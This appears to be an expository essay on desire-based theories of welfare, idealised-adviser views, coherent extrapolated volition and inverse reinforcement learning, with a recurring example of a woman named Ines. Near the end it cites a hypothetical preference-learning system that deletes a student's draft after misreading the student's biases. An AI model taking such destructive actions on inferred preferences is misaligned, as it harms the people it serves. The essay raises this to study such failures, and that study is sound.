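Some desire theorists would go further and call a change of desire rational if it made a person's desires more coherent, for instance by removing a desire she wished she didn't have. *The Desire Machine* gives several reasons to doubt this test. An adult's desires are not a coherent extension of the ones she had at five, but she was not irrational to grow up. A person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Even if coherence could show that nobody should enter the machine, it would not show that people have less welfare once inside.

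The paper's own solution is to give a satisfied desire more weight the more desirable its object is for the person who has it. The author admits that this gives up the idea that people's desires are the only standard.

### An idealised adviser

Suikkanen (2011), in *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness*, attributes the rationality to an imaginary adviser. His theory is about being happy over a stretch of one's life, which he distinguishes from welfare. But he allows that if welfare consists in satisfied desires, a life high in welfare might not need anything more.

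He starts from a problem that Fred Feldman raised. Timmy is cheerful, always busy with things he enjoys, and never thinks about his life. If happiness requires him to judge that his life matches his ideal plan, Timmy is not happy. Asking what he would judge if he stopped to think does not help, because reflecting would change the life he is supposed to be judging. It might depress him and lead him to call his whole life worthless.

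Michael Smith had dealt with a similar problem about what is worth doing. He discusses a woman who has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that she will hit her opponent if she goes to shake hands. If she were fully rational, she would stay calm, and shaking hands would be fine. Smith therefore considers what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual, angry state, which is to keep away.

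Suikkanen applies this to whole lives. Ann has an idealised counterpart who knows what Ann likes, wants and values at each stage of her life, and draws up the best plan for Ann as she is. Ann is happy to the degree that her life matches this plan. Timmy's counterpart would give him a plan with no reflection in it, so Timmy is happy. People who have just found a dollar tend to report being more satisfied with their lives, but Ann's counterpart works from her stable attitudes, so neither finding a dollar nor a sudden interest in the throne would change the plan.

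Whether Ann's desires must be rational depends on how the adviser draws up the plan. In the simplest version, the adviser takes Ann's attitudes as they are and tries to satisfy as many of them as possible, so only the planning has to be rational. But an adviser who counted satisfied attitudes would have reason to accept Parfit's drug, since it adds another satisfied attitude every morning. A version limited to Ann's strongest, most deeply held and best-integrated attitudes would probably avoid this. In a third version, the adviser first makes Ann's attitudes informed and coherent, which removes her desire for nights at the pub if it conflicts with her more fundamental desire to work the next day.

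None of these versions clearly excludes counting grass. Suikkanen can exclude it by supposing that the adviser also knows which lives are objectively good, but he acknowledges that this weakens people's authority over their own happiness, a trade-off Sidgwick also faced.

### Infants, animals and surprises

Plant's other main objection concerns beings that cannot form a view of their lives. He imagines an owner who is cold and sets his dog on fire. The dog howls, but it does not judge that its life as a whole is going worse. If welfare consists in such judgements, the fire does not harm the dog. The same would hold for infants and some people with cognitive disabilities.

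It is not credible that all these beings assess their lives. As a rough test, Plant looks at which animals recognise themselves in a mirror. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed, while giant pandas and sea lions have failed. He doesn't think it helps to consider what the dog would judge if it could, since that would be the opinion of a cleverer creature, and we could equally speculate about how Mount Everest would rate its existence. Plant also objects to the view that pleasure is good for beings without life plans and satisfaction with life is good for everyone else, because it gives up the idea that individuals decide what is good for them.

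A global desire theorist could instead count local desires unless a global preference already takes account of them. This fits better with Parfit's reasoning. He leaves out the addict's morning desires because the addict has already considered them in forming a preference about the whole. A burning dog has formed no such preference, so there is no reason to ignore its desire for the pain to stop. This view is more complicated than Parfit's, and it needs an account of what happens as a child grows up and begins to consider her own desires. But it avoids the absurd conclusion about the dog, and it also counts an adult's local desires where she has no view of the larger matter.

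Charles Larmore's criticism of life plans concerns people who could have one. His chapter on the subject in *The Autonomy of Morality* opens with a section called "A Philosophical Prejudice". According to a reviewer of the book, the prejudice is that one ought to live by a plan, and Larmore objects that many important goods take us by surprise. Mintoff defends the ideal of living by a plan and traces it from Aristotle to Rawls. *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life* (Steinfath, 2023) sides with the critics. It combines Bratman's theory and Rawls's life plan into a "planning conception" and rejects that conception's picture of the future as something we can rationally shape to suit our ends.

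Larmore's point is about how to live, and someone could accept it while holding that welfare depends on global desires. Suppose Ines meets her future spouse on an unfamiliar street. If only the plan she had that morning counted, the marriage would add nothing to her welfare. But a global theorist can consider how she feels about her life once she is married. The criticism therefore does much more damage to a theory that measures a life against a plan fixed in advance than to one that allows for preferences the person forms later.

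### Preferences that depend on the life led

Allowing for later preferences creates a difficulty, because those preferences can depend on which choice the person makes. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher choosing between a job in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, who will come to prefer whichever life he leads. Bykvist also imagines someone unsure about marriage who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

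Bykvist considers only attitudes to whole lives and assumes that these attitudes are rational in the limited sense of being internally coherent. In the grid below, a positive number means a woman favours a life, a negative number means she is against it, and zero means she is neutral.

| | Her attitude to life 1 | Her attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

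It seems plausible that a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. Life 2 is then good for her (6) and life 1 is not (0), so life 1 cannot be better for her than life 2. It also seems plausible that if she would prefer one life to another whichever she led, the preferred life is better for her. She would prefer life 1 whether she led life 1 (0 against −2) or life 2 (8 against 6), so life 1 is better for her, which contradicts the first result.

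Bykvist gives up the second principle. To compare two lives, he counts only the attitude the person would have to each life while leading it. These attitudes are the numbers on the grid's diagonal, 0 and 6, so life 2 is better.

Better information would not remove the problem. A woman who learned that she would stop favouring marriage once she was married might lose interest in it, but not if she held the ideal that marriage is sacred whatever anyone feels about it. Differences in personality and ideals can remain even when people know the facts and reason well. This also weakens a contrast Plant draws. He claims that desires formed with full information and enough time to think would be stable, because nothing could then change the person's mind. Bykvist shows that such desires could still differ from one possible life to another.

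In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood describes a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop you missing your old life. If we make the diagonal comparison, judging each life by the desires you would have in it, the new life could easily come out better, because your old one has some frustrations. This uncomfortable result may tempt people to judge both lives by the desires they actually have.

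But Parfit shows that this leads to contradictions. Suppose you stay home to read *King Lear* and never regret it, and that you would never have regretted going to a party instead either. If your actual preferences determine which evening is better, each would have been better than the other. Bykvist adds that a person could not use this standard to choose, because which life was best would depend on which one she was going to lead.

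Sumner's autonomy condition might exclude preferences that come from a pill. It would then be unclear which preferences to use in assessing the new life, since the person no longer has the old ones. Bykvist does not claim to settle this. His model assumes that people keep the same attitudes throughout their lives, and he leaves aside the creation of new desires and conflicts between desires held at different times.

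### Ines's plans

On the global theory, Ines's phone game matters only through what she wants for her evenings as a whole. Her morning regret may be only annoyance about the night before. But if it expresses a lasting preference for a life without the game, no number of cravings counts against that preference. The system would gain nothing by removing the regret alone, although it could when every desire was included in the sum. It could still gain by changing her view of how to spend her evenings, and only something like the autonomy condition would rule that out.

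In version A her project counts in full, since the theory does not require her to have a reason for it. Rawls's test would not change this if she would still choose the walking if she knew all the facts. A theorist who wants to exclude the project has to say, as Sidgwick would, that it is not worth wanting, and then explain why stamp collecting is worth wanting.

In version C one of her two global desires will go unmet, so the system has to compare the two lives. Suppose that if she stayed, she would favour her life to degree 4. If she emigrated, she would favour her new life to degree 7, but would favour the life she would have had by staying to degree 9. On Bykvist's view emigrating is better for her, although she would disagree after the move. The system can make this comparison without her first making her plans consistent, but it has to predict what she would think of lives she has not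 led.

Global theorists disagree about Version B. If her desire counts as it stands, finishing the streets benefits her, even if she wants the walk only as part of a life in which she wins the prize and that larger desire will be frustrated. Parfit would consider what she would prefer if she knew there was no prize, and Sumner would deny that her satisfaction counts if the news would destroy it. If she has come to love the walking for its own sake, she may well prefer to go on after hearing the truth, and then all three views count the plan as good for her.

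## Counting the desires a person would have if informed and rational

To decide whether Ines's plan in version B is good for her, Parfit would consider what she would prefer if she knew there was no prize. She doesn't have that preference yet. It is an idealised desire, and many philosophers have held that such desires determine a person's welfare.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples that make the view attractive because in each, a person's desires don't match what would benefit them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the two are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Loeb (1995) traces theories of this kind to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link with what motivates her and that her motives improve when she knows the facts.

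### What the procedure adds and removes

Each version starts from the person's own desires and adjusts them to what she would want if she had more information or made fewer errors. The versions differ in how much information they add and how many errors they remove.

Sidgwick, who considered such a view without accepting it, imagined that the person had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting something would be like. He also imagined that she thought she could get it, which matters for people who have stopped wanting what seems out of reach. These assumptions remove ignorance and weak imagination, but they remove conflicts between desires and weakness of will only if a vivid forecast happens to cure them.

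Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at the moments when they bear on the desire. Nobody praises or scolds her, so any change comes from the facts alone. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit her in childhood might lose the fear after dwelling often enough on how rarely dogs bite. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. Because this test does not depend on whether a thing is worth wanting, a desire counts as rational even if someone's upbringing has fixed it too firmly for facts to change.

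Peter Railton's version is more demanding. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), who examine what such theories mean for AI, quote his 1986 definition of a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" under certain conditions. He must be fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, make no cognitive errors, and have no lapses of instrumental rationality (failures to take the means to his own ends).

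Other versions have weaker requirements. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, such as the belief that a glass of petrol contains gin. David Lewis required an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

### The ideal self as an adviser

A fully informed person has different needs from an ordinary one. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and so doesn't want to look it up. Heathwood discusses a similar example from James Griffin, who thought he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it. Giving him caviar now would not benefit him, because he has not acquired the taste.

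Railton avoids this problem the same way Smith did for the angry squash player, by considering what the ideal self wants for the actual person. Griffin's ideal self may love caviar and still not want the actual Griffin to eat it. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" views.

But an adviser might not be kind. Heathwood imagines one who finds the actual person's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wishes him ill. If we require the adviser to care only about the person's welfare, the theory becomes circular, because it then defines a person's good as whatever someone who wants his good would want for him.

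Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a further difficulty in the idea that the adviser wants the person to *want* something. The adviser cannot want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have, so she must be able to acquire it rationally. The adviser can therefore recommend only what it could support with information it could reliably convey to her, which may leave much of its superior knowledge unusable.

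### Whether one person can judge every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. He assumed that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. In one of his examples, someone who has had many kisses cannot find out what her other possible first kisses would have been like, because she can no longer experience a kiss as her first.

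Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible remedy. The ideal self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and remembers them all at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, and the ideal self's outlook may have changed so much since a given life that it misjudges that life. The process might also drive the ideal self mad. Stipulating that it stays sane may not help, because anyone who could stay sane might be too unlike the original person to set the standard for what is good for her.

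Sobel had two other objections. A person's outlook changes over time, so idealising her at different ages produces several advisers, who may disagree. Also, an adviser used to perfection might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might think the same of themselves if an accident left them with severe mental damage. The adviser would be judging the life by how far it falls short of the adviser's own, rather than by how good it is for the person living it.

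Rosati makes a related argument, which Norlin (1995) illustrates with ice cream. A person can compare licorice and peach from a neutral position because choosing one over the other does not change her tastes. But when she chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, she is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change character so completely that it would have no character of its own from which to prefer either.

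Rosati also doubts that the adviser's opinion would matter to the person. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand her situation, the adviser must feel what her friends feel, and it may then want her to be gentler. If she has no empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and doesn't see why she should order it just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

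Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* collects several replies. Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do when they rank ice creams. Anton Tupa argues that someone can assess a life without taking up the outlook of the person living it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's motives can include her ideals about what kind of person to be, so her informed self would take those ideals into account.

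Norlin replies by lowering the standard to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati's arguments do not apply to this standard, because they concern an adviser who knows everything about the options. The lower standard seems enough for desires about pineapple, and probably for those about most careers. But a person who has learned all she can may still misjudge a life she cannot imagine, and the theory then counts her misjudgement as correct. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that the limitations these theories idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If Sobel is right, more information can make a person a worse judge of her own good.

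### The order in which information arrives

Even an adviser who could take in everything would have to learn it in some order. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that the order might change what the adviser ends up valuing, as it does for real people. In his example, you meet Suzy, who admires the Stoics. You follow her to Delaware for her medical training, take up Seneca and make libertarian friends. If you had read other books or met other people first, you might have come to care about different things and read Seneca differently when you got to him.

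He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her, a change she would call brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. If her idealised self has to read the novel, her idealised values are selfish. Otherwise, someone has to explain why a novel without errors should be excluded.

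The theorist can hope that a person would reach similar values in most of the orders in which she could learn the facts. Carlsmith thinks some agreement is likely, since few of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. Where a person's informed selves disagree, the theorist can say that neither option is better for her. This is acceptable when the options are close, just as we accept borderline cases of baldness. It is less satisfying when one informed self would devote her life to others and another would not.

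### Whether a desire theorist has any reason to idealise

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raised an objection to subjectivists that would apply even if everyone agreed on how to determine what a person would want if informed and rational. Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her, rather than just helping her detect what is good.

Enoch compares idealising desires to maintaining a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a better watch tracks it more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to change the battery. In the same way, Enoch argues, improving a person's desires makes sense if they track an independent fact about what is good for her. Subjectivists deny that there is such a fact. They can count actual desires and accept implausible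 verdicts, or they can idealise and get better verdicts without a justification for idealising that fits their own view.

Enoch thinks that getting better verdicts is not enough of a reason to idealise, because many different theories could be built to give the same verdicts. He also considers the argument that people ordinarily trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. He replies that they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth to discover. But he concedes that his arguments do not defeat a subjectivist who sets out to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many of the best-known idealisers, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis, presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

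Sobel's main reply is that the procedure does have an independent fact to get right, which is what the option is like, not whether it is good. He describes a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The testers clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to something else, such as toothpaste. They do not need to know which flavour she ought to prefer, or even which flavour is which. According to Sobel, a desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense a desire for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. Someone who thinks that desires determine welfare therefore has a reason to prefer informed ones.

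Enoch also claims that subjectivists should count actual desires by default, because otherwise a person's good could be alien to her. Sobel answers that people are rarely alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, it would be odd to refuse to ask local people about restaurants because the desires formed after hearing their answers would seem alien. People are also alienated from some of the desires they actually have.

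Sobel's reply to Enoch works, but it justifies less than Railton's version requires. It explains why a person should have an accurate picture of each option, but not why her desires should be consistent, why her calmer judgement should override her cravings or why she should be able to give reasons. Sobel mentions a broader rationale, that a better-informed person is more rational and that more rational desires have authority, but he sets it aside because most idealisers do not seem to have had it in mind. The rationale he defends requires correcting false beliefs, but it may not require correcting other kinds of irrationality.

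### Reaching the same verdicts without idealising

Several philosophers think that a person's actual attitudes can determine her welfare if the theorist chooses the right ones. As Sobel describes Hubin's approach, if a person is disappointed when she gets something, that is a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. The unhappy bride wanted a loving marriage and was wrong about how to get one. Correcting her would then require information about means but no hypothetical desires.

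Eden Lin argues, in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), that a theory can judge whether something is good for a person by the attitudes they have in the possible life that contains it. In the life in which he eats the pineapple, he likes it, so it is good for him there. In the life in which she marries her sweetheart, she does not care for the marriage. Neither person has to be ideally informed or rational. Bykvist similarly judges each life by the attitudes the person would have while leading it, so the billionaire's pill raises a question for Lin's approach too.

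Heathwood does not idealise desires because the later harms of a mistake already count against it. He adds that idealising relies on an empirical guess about what an informed person would want. Someone who knew he was allergic to cherries would probably stop wanting cherry pie, but he might not. If he still wanted it, the informed-desire theory would count getting it as good for him, whereas the sum of his satisfactions and frustrations would show that he is better off without it.

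The two approaches often require an AI system to make the same prediction. For example, the system has to predict how pineapple would taste to a person both to estimate what she would think of it if she were fully informed and to estimate whether she would like it in the life in which she eats it. The approaches give different answers when someone would be happy with an option only because she never learned the facts, or when learning them would spoil her enjoyment of something harmless.

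### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar procedure, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as a goal for a very capable AI. He described it as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that does what most people would predictably want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. For instance, nearly everyone might agree that they did not want to be turned into paperclips, but they would not all agree about pizza toppings.

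A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently written by Yudkowsky, explains how the procedure might work for one person. Someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The AI first models how she makes decisions. An accurate model predicts that she will drink the bleach, so the AI should not simply do what the model predicts. Instead, it separates what she wants for its own sake from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again, which now predicts that she would choose water.

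This is close to Sidgwick's forecast, restated as a computation. The comment's analogy is programming a computer to play chess. Defining a good move in terms of winning positions helps the programmer, because a program can approximate that definition even if no computer can search every line of play. Defining it as a wise move that nobody will later regret doesn't help. But the bleach example assumes that the system can distinguish the woman's desires from her beliefs. According to the comment itself, an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and it would be hard to get coherent advice from it.

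CEV also differs from the philosophical theories in its purpose. Muehlhauser and Williamson stress that an ideal-adviser theory is meant to define a person's good, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a method of finding out, so it can tolerate some mistakes. It also covers more than welfare. People want things for their children and for strangers, and some would knowingly sacrifice their own good, so a system that learned a woman's extrapolated wishes would still have to work out which concerned her own welfare.

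### The old objections applied to CEV

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that a system probably cannot extrapolate humanity's wishes without partly extrapolating individuals' wishes, so Sobel's objections might apply to CEV as well. To answer these objections, they adapt an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The system would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament, where they would vote and trade with one another.

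The parliament lets the system combine conflicting advice. It also avoids Sobel's two objections to amnesia, because no member has to live several lives and forget them. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the members might still think the actual person better off dead. No member would have lived every life, so the members might misjudge some lives. If most of the simulated lives led to madness, a parliament chosen at random would be mad. Simulations detailed enough to be accurate might also be beings to whom the system's designers had responsibilities.

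One reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between people. The reply attributed above to Yudkowsky describes the parliament as only the best model offered so far. A vote produces a decision, but someone still has to choose the voting rule and the members.

The same reply suggests that the adviser who would rather see the person dead has kept a human habit of judging things as gains or losses from its own position, and that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. This habit also leads people into circular preferences, so the system would have to remove it anyway to make their preferences coherent. The adviser would then judge the person's life by how it goes for her rather than by how far it falls below the adviser's own.

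The reply also rejects the assumption that the best judge of a life is someone who has lived it. Yudkowsky would think heroin was a wonderful idea if he became addicted to it, but he does not want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him heroin now. That seems right, so the AI must distinguish experiences that teach a person something from ones that corrupt her judgement.

### Carlsmith on who chooses the procedure

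Carlsmith doubts there is any neutral way to draw this distinction. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular place in its program. Its designers could make it more intelligent while checking that the goal stayed the same, and they would not need to idealise it to find out what its goal was. In people, values, beliefs and habits are mixed together, and idealisation is supposed to turn the mixture into a coherent set of values. But if a person's real values are whatever idealisation produces, nobody can check that it has preserved them.

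The difficulty grows the more the person is improved. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light. The patterns are not conscious, and he cannot explain their appeal to the actual Joe, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may understand something precious, or he may have changed so much that the actual Joe has no special reason to defer to him.

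A person can have full information and still have conflicting desires. Full information might seem a neutral standard because it only requires knowing all the facts, but it does not specify how to handle those conflicts. If a person cannot work out from ordinary facts what to want for its own sake, more facts of the same kind may not help.

The designers could instead use the procedure that the person herself endorses, but she may be undecided about that too, or mistaken. It is also unclear why her opinions about her desires should outrank the desires themselves. Ines wants to play the phone game and wishes she didn't. If the designers use a procedure that turns her into the person she wishes she were, they have already favored that wish over her desire to play.

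To use the idealisation procedure that a person would endorse after being idealised, the designers must first choose a way to idealise her, which raises the same question again. Her approval of a procedure after undergoing it is not enough to justify it either, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that people can give the views of their hypothetical selves more or less authority, but that they have to decide how much. This makes idealised desires more a source of advice than a standard that an AI could discover. The conclusion doesn't affect the bleach case, because the woman who reaches for the glass already wants water. It matters most for people whose deepest desires conflict or could develop in several directions.

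### Ines's three plans

In version A, Ines has no false belief for the procedure to correct. Sidgwick's forecast would include the sore feet, the dull streets near the ring road and the other ways she could spend her weekends. She might lose interest, but nothing in the story suggests that she would. Brandt's process could remove the desire if the tedium came vividly to mind often enough. If the desire persisted, the project would count as rational even though she can give no reason for it. Railton's adviser might be bored by the idea and still want Ines, as she is, to continue. Her plan therefore survives unless a theorist adds a requirement that she have a reason, which information alone does not supply.

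The result in version B depends on why she walks. If she wants only the prize, correcting her false belief removes her desire to walk the streets under every version of the procedure. If she has come to love the walking, the result also depends on when the system corrects that belief. If it changes only her present belief about the prize, she may be disappointed for a week and then go on walking. If it reruns her life from the day before she heard about the prize, this time with the truth, she never starts walking and so never comes to love it.

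Third, Ines might learn where her love of walking came from and turn against it. Carlsmith describes a woman who feels passionately about a cause and would reject her feelings if she knew they came from a wish to impress a friend. Ines might likewise reject a passion that began with a mistake, or she might find its origin funny. The adviser needs to predict her reaction, but Sobel's rationale gives it no reason to discount her desire to walk because of its origin if she knows exactly what the walking is like and still wants it.

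In version C, the procedure must resolve the conflict, because an adviser with no lapses of instrumental rationality would not plan both to stay and to leave. She might finish the streets first and emigrate a year later. If she cannot postpone the move, she must drop one plan, and consistency alone does not determine which. A vivid forecast of life abroad may settle the choice, but the outcome may depend on what she pictures first. The remaining streets may look trivial if she starts with the new country, while leaving may look like a betrayal if she starts with finishing the last street.

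A parliament of five informed versions of Ines might not settle the question either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three members rate emigrating at 6 and staying at 5, and the other two rate emigrating at 2 and staying at 9. By majority vote, she emigrates. If the ratings are added up instead, staying wins by 33 to 22, so she stays and finishes the streets.

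## Estimating desires from choices that contain errors

An informed adviser would have to know what Ines wants now before working out what she would want with better information. The actual-desire theorist also has to know what she wants now, and how strongly, but the intensities in the sums for her evenings were invented. A system that watched her would have to estimate the real ones from her choices, some of which may be mistakes. The usual method for this is inverse reinforcement learning.

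### From choices to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function and searches for the behaviour that scores highest. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's behaviour and estimates the reward function from it. "Reward" here means a number for how much the person wants an outcome, not a treat or a feeling of pleasure, and nobody observes it directly.

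The system records what the person chose and what else they could have chosen. Its designers supply a choice model, which gives the probability of each choice for any reward function the person might have. They also supply a prior, which states how probable each candidate reward function is before any choices come in. The system then updates by Bayes' rule:

P(reward function | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward function) × P(reward function)

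The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A candidate becomes more probable if someone with that reward function would have been likely to make these choices. The system assigns a probability to each candidate, and it can use all of these probabilities when it acts or take the most probable candidate as its estimate.

How accurate the estimate must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system built only to imitate people can use a wrong reward function as long as it helps the imitation. A system meant to find out what people want needs the right reward function.

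### The Boltzmann rule and Ines's thirty evenings

If the choice model assumed that people always take the option they value most, one evening of walking would be enough to rule out the hypothesis that Ines prefers the game. Designers therefore usually allow for noise. The most common choice model is the Boltzmann rule, also called noisy rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the later reward the person can expect from it. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow these values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls β the "rationality constant", but β has nothing to do with whether the things a person values are worth wanting.

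Suppose that over thirty evenings Ines plays her phone game on 27 and goes walking on 3. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two values:

P(game) / P(walk) = exp(β × (value of game − value of walk))

The observed ratio is 27/3 = 9. With β = 1, the best-fitting difference is ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the game. With β = 2 it would be 1.1, and with β = 0.5 it would be 4.4. Changing β changes the size of the difference but not its direction. This rule assumes that people make larger mistakes less often, so it assigns a higher value to whichever of two options a person chooses more often.

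Now suppose the designers think the game has a pull on Ines that does not reflect how much she values it. They add a temptation term of 3 to the game in the choice model, and keep β = 1:

exp(value of game + 3 − value of walk) = 9

The difference in value is now 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, so walking is better by about 0.8. The original result, which favored the game, reverses once the temptation term exceeds 2.2.

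The Bayesian version of the calculation shows how confident each system would be. It compares two reward functions, one in which the game is better by 2.2 and one in which walking is better by 0.8, and treats them as equally probable beforehand. Under the plain Boltzmann rule, the odds after the thirty evenings are about ten billion to one that Ines values the game more. With the temptation term, the odds are about 400 to one that she values walking more.

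Watching her for longer would not help, because if she played on 270 of 300 evenings, each system would become even more certain of its own conclusion. We also cannot tell from the count which choice model is right, since both fit a person who plays nine evenings in ten. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general.

### Building known biases into the choice model

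A temptation term of 3 is hard to defend without an explanation of its source. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) takes its explanation from psychology. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value.

The bias they modelled is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* sets how steeply the person discounts. If *k* = 1 and *d* is in days, 100 dollars today counts as 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the 100 dollars. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one, but on day 30 they switch to the smaller one.

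The earlier invented numbers for Ines's evenings fit this pattern. An evening of play gave her 4 at once and took away 5 the next day through regret and tiredness, for a total of −1. Discounted with *k* = 1, tomorrow's 5 counts as 2.5 tonight, so playing looks worth 1.5. Viewed from a week ahead, the same evening looks worth 4/8 − 5/9, slightly below zero. So she could sincerely plan not to play next Tuesday and then play when Tuesday came.

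Evans and colleagues distinguished people who foresee this change of mind from people who don't. In their simulated town, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but expects to give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program considered many possible people with different preferences and beliefs, who also varied in how steeply they discounted, whether they foresaw their own lapses and how noisy their choices were. From Alice's path, it inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she valued the cafe somewhat more than the donuts and did not foresee the temptation.

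In three episodes, the same person went to the donut shop twice and to the cafe once, by Beth's longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. For Ines, this suggests that the circumstances of a choice can matter more than how often she makes it. If she sometimes leaves her phone at work so that she cannot play, a system of this kind would treat that as strong evidence that she would rather not play.

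The program also allowed for false beliefs. Someone who walks towards a closed noodle shop may want noodles and not know that it has closed. A system that watched Ines in version B could consider that she may be walking because she expects a prize, although her route alone might not reveal what she expects.

To check whether the program's inferences were sensible, the researchers asked people to make the same judgements. One group of 120 people rated explanations of paths like Alice's and Beth's, knowing that the walker had accurate information and had previously preferred the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and to avoiding it. Other groups, who lacked that background, more often mentioned false beliefs or a liking for one particular donut shop. In the three-episode case, 54% of 50 people thought the person preferred the cafe. The researchers describe this as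 agreement with the program, but the reported margin of ±7 points includes an even split. Agreement with human judges can show only that the program interprets behaviour as people do, and Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard.

### Learning the biases from data

Designers who write a bias into the choice model may pick the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through the last nights and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

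Shah and colleagues tried to infer a person's biases along with their reward function. They trained a neural network to represent how a person gets from a reward function to a plan, assuming that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. They tested this on twelve simulated agents moving around random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half also chose with some randomness. The researchers then planned with the inferred reward function and measured what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

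| How the system modelled the agents' planning | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they always chose the best option | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks whose rewards it already knew | 89.5% |
| Learned it without known rewards, starting from near-rational planning | 86.4% |
| Learned it without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

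Learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model, but only when the researchers gave the system thousands of examples with known rewards or started it from the assumption that the agents were close to rational. From behaviour alone, it learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their moves better. For the perfectly rational agent, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rational planning. A company that judged a system by how well it predicted its users' next clicks could therefore pick one that was wrong about what they wanted.

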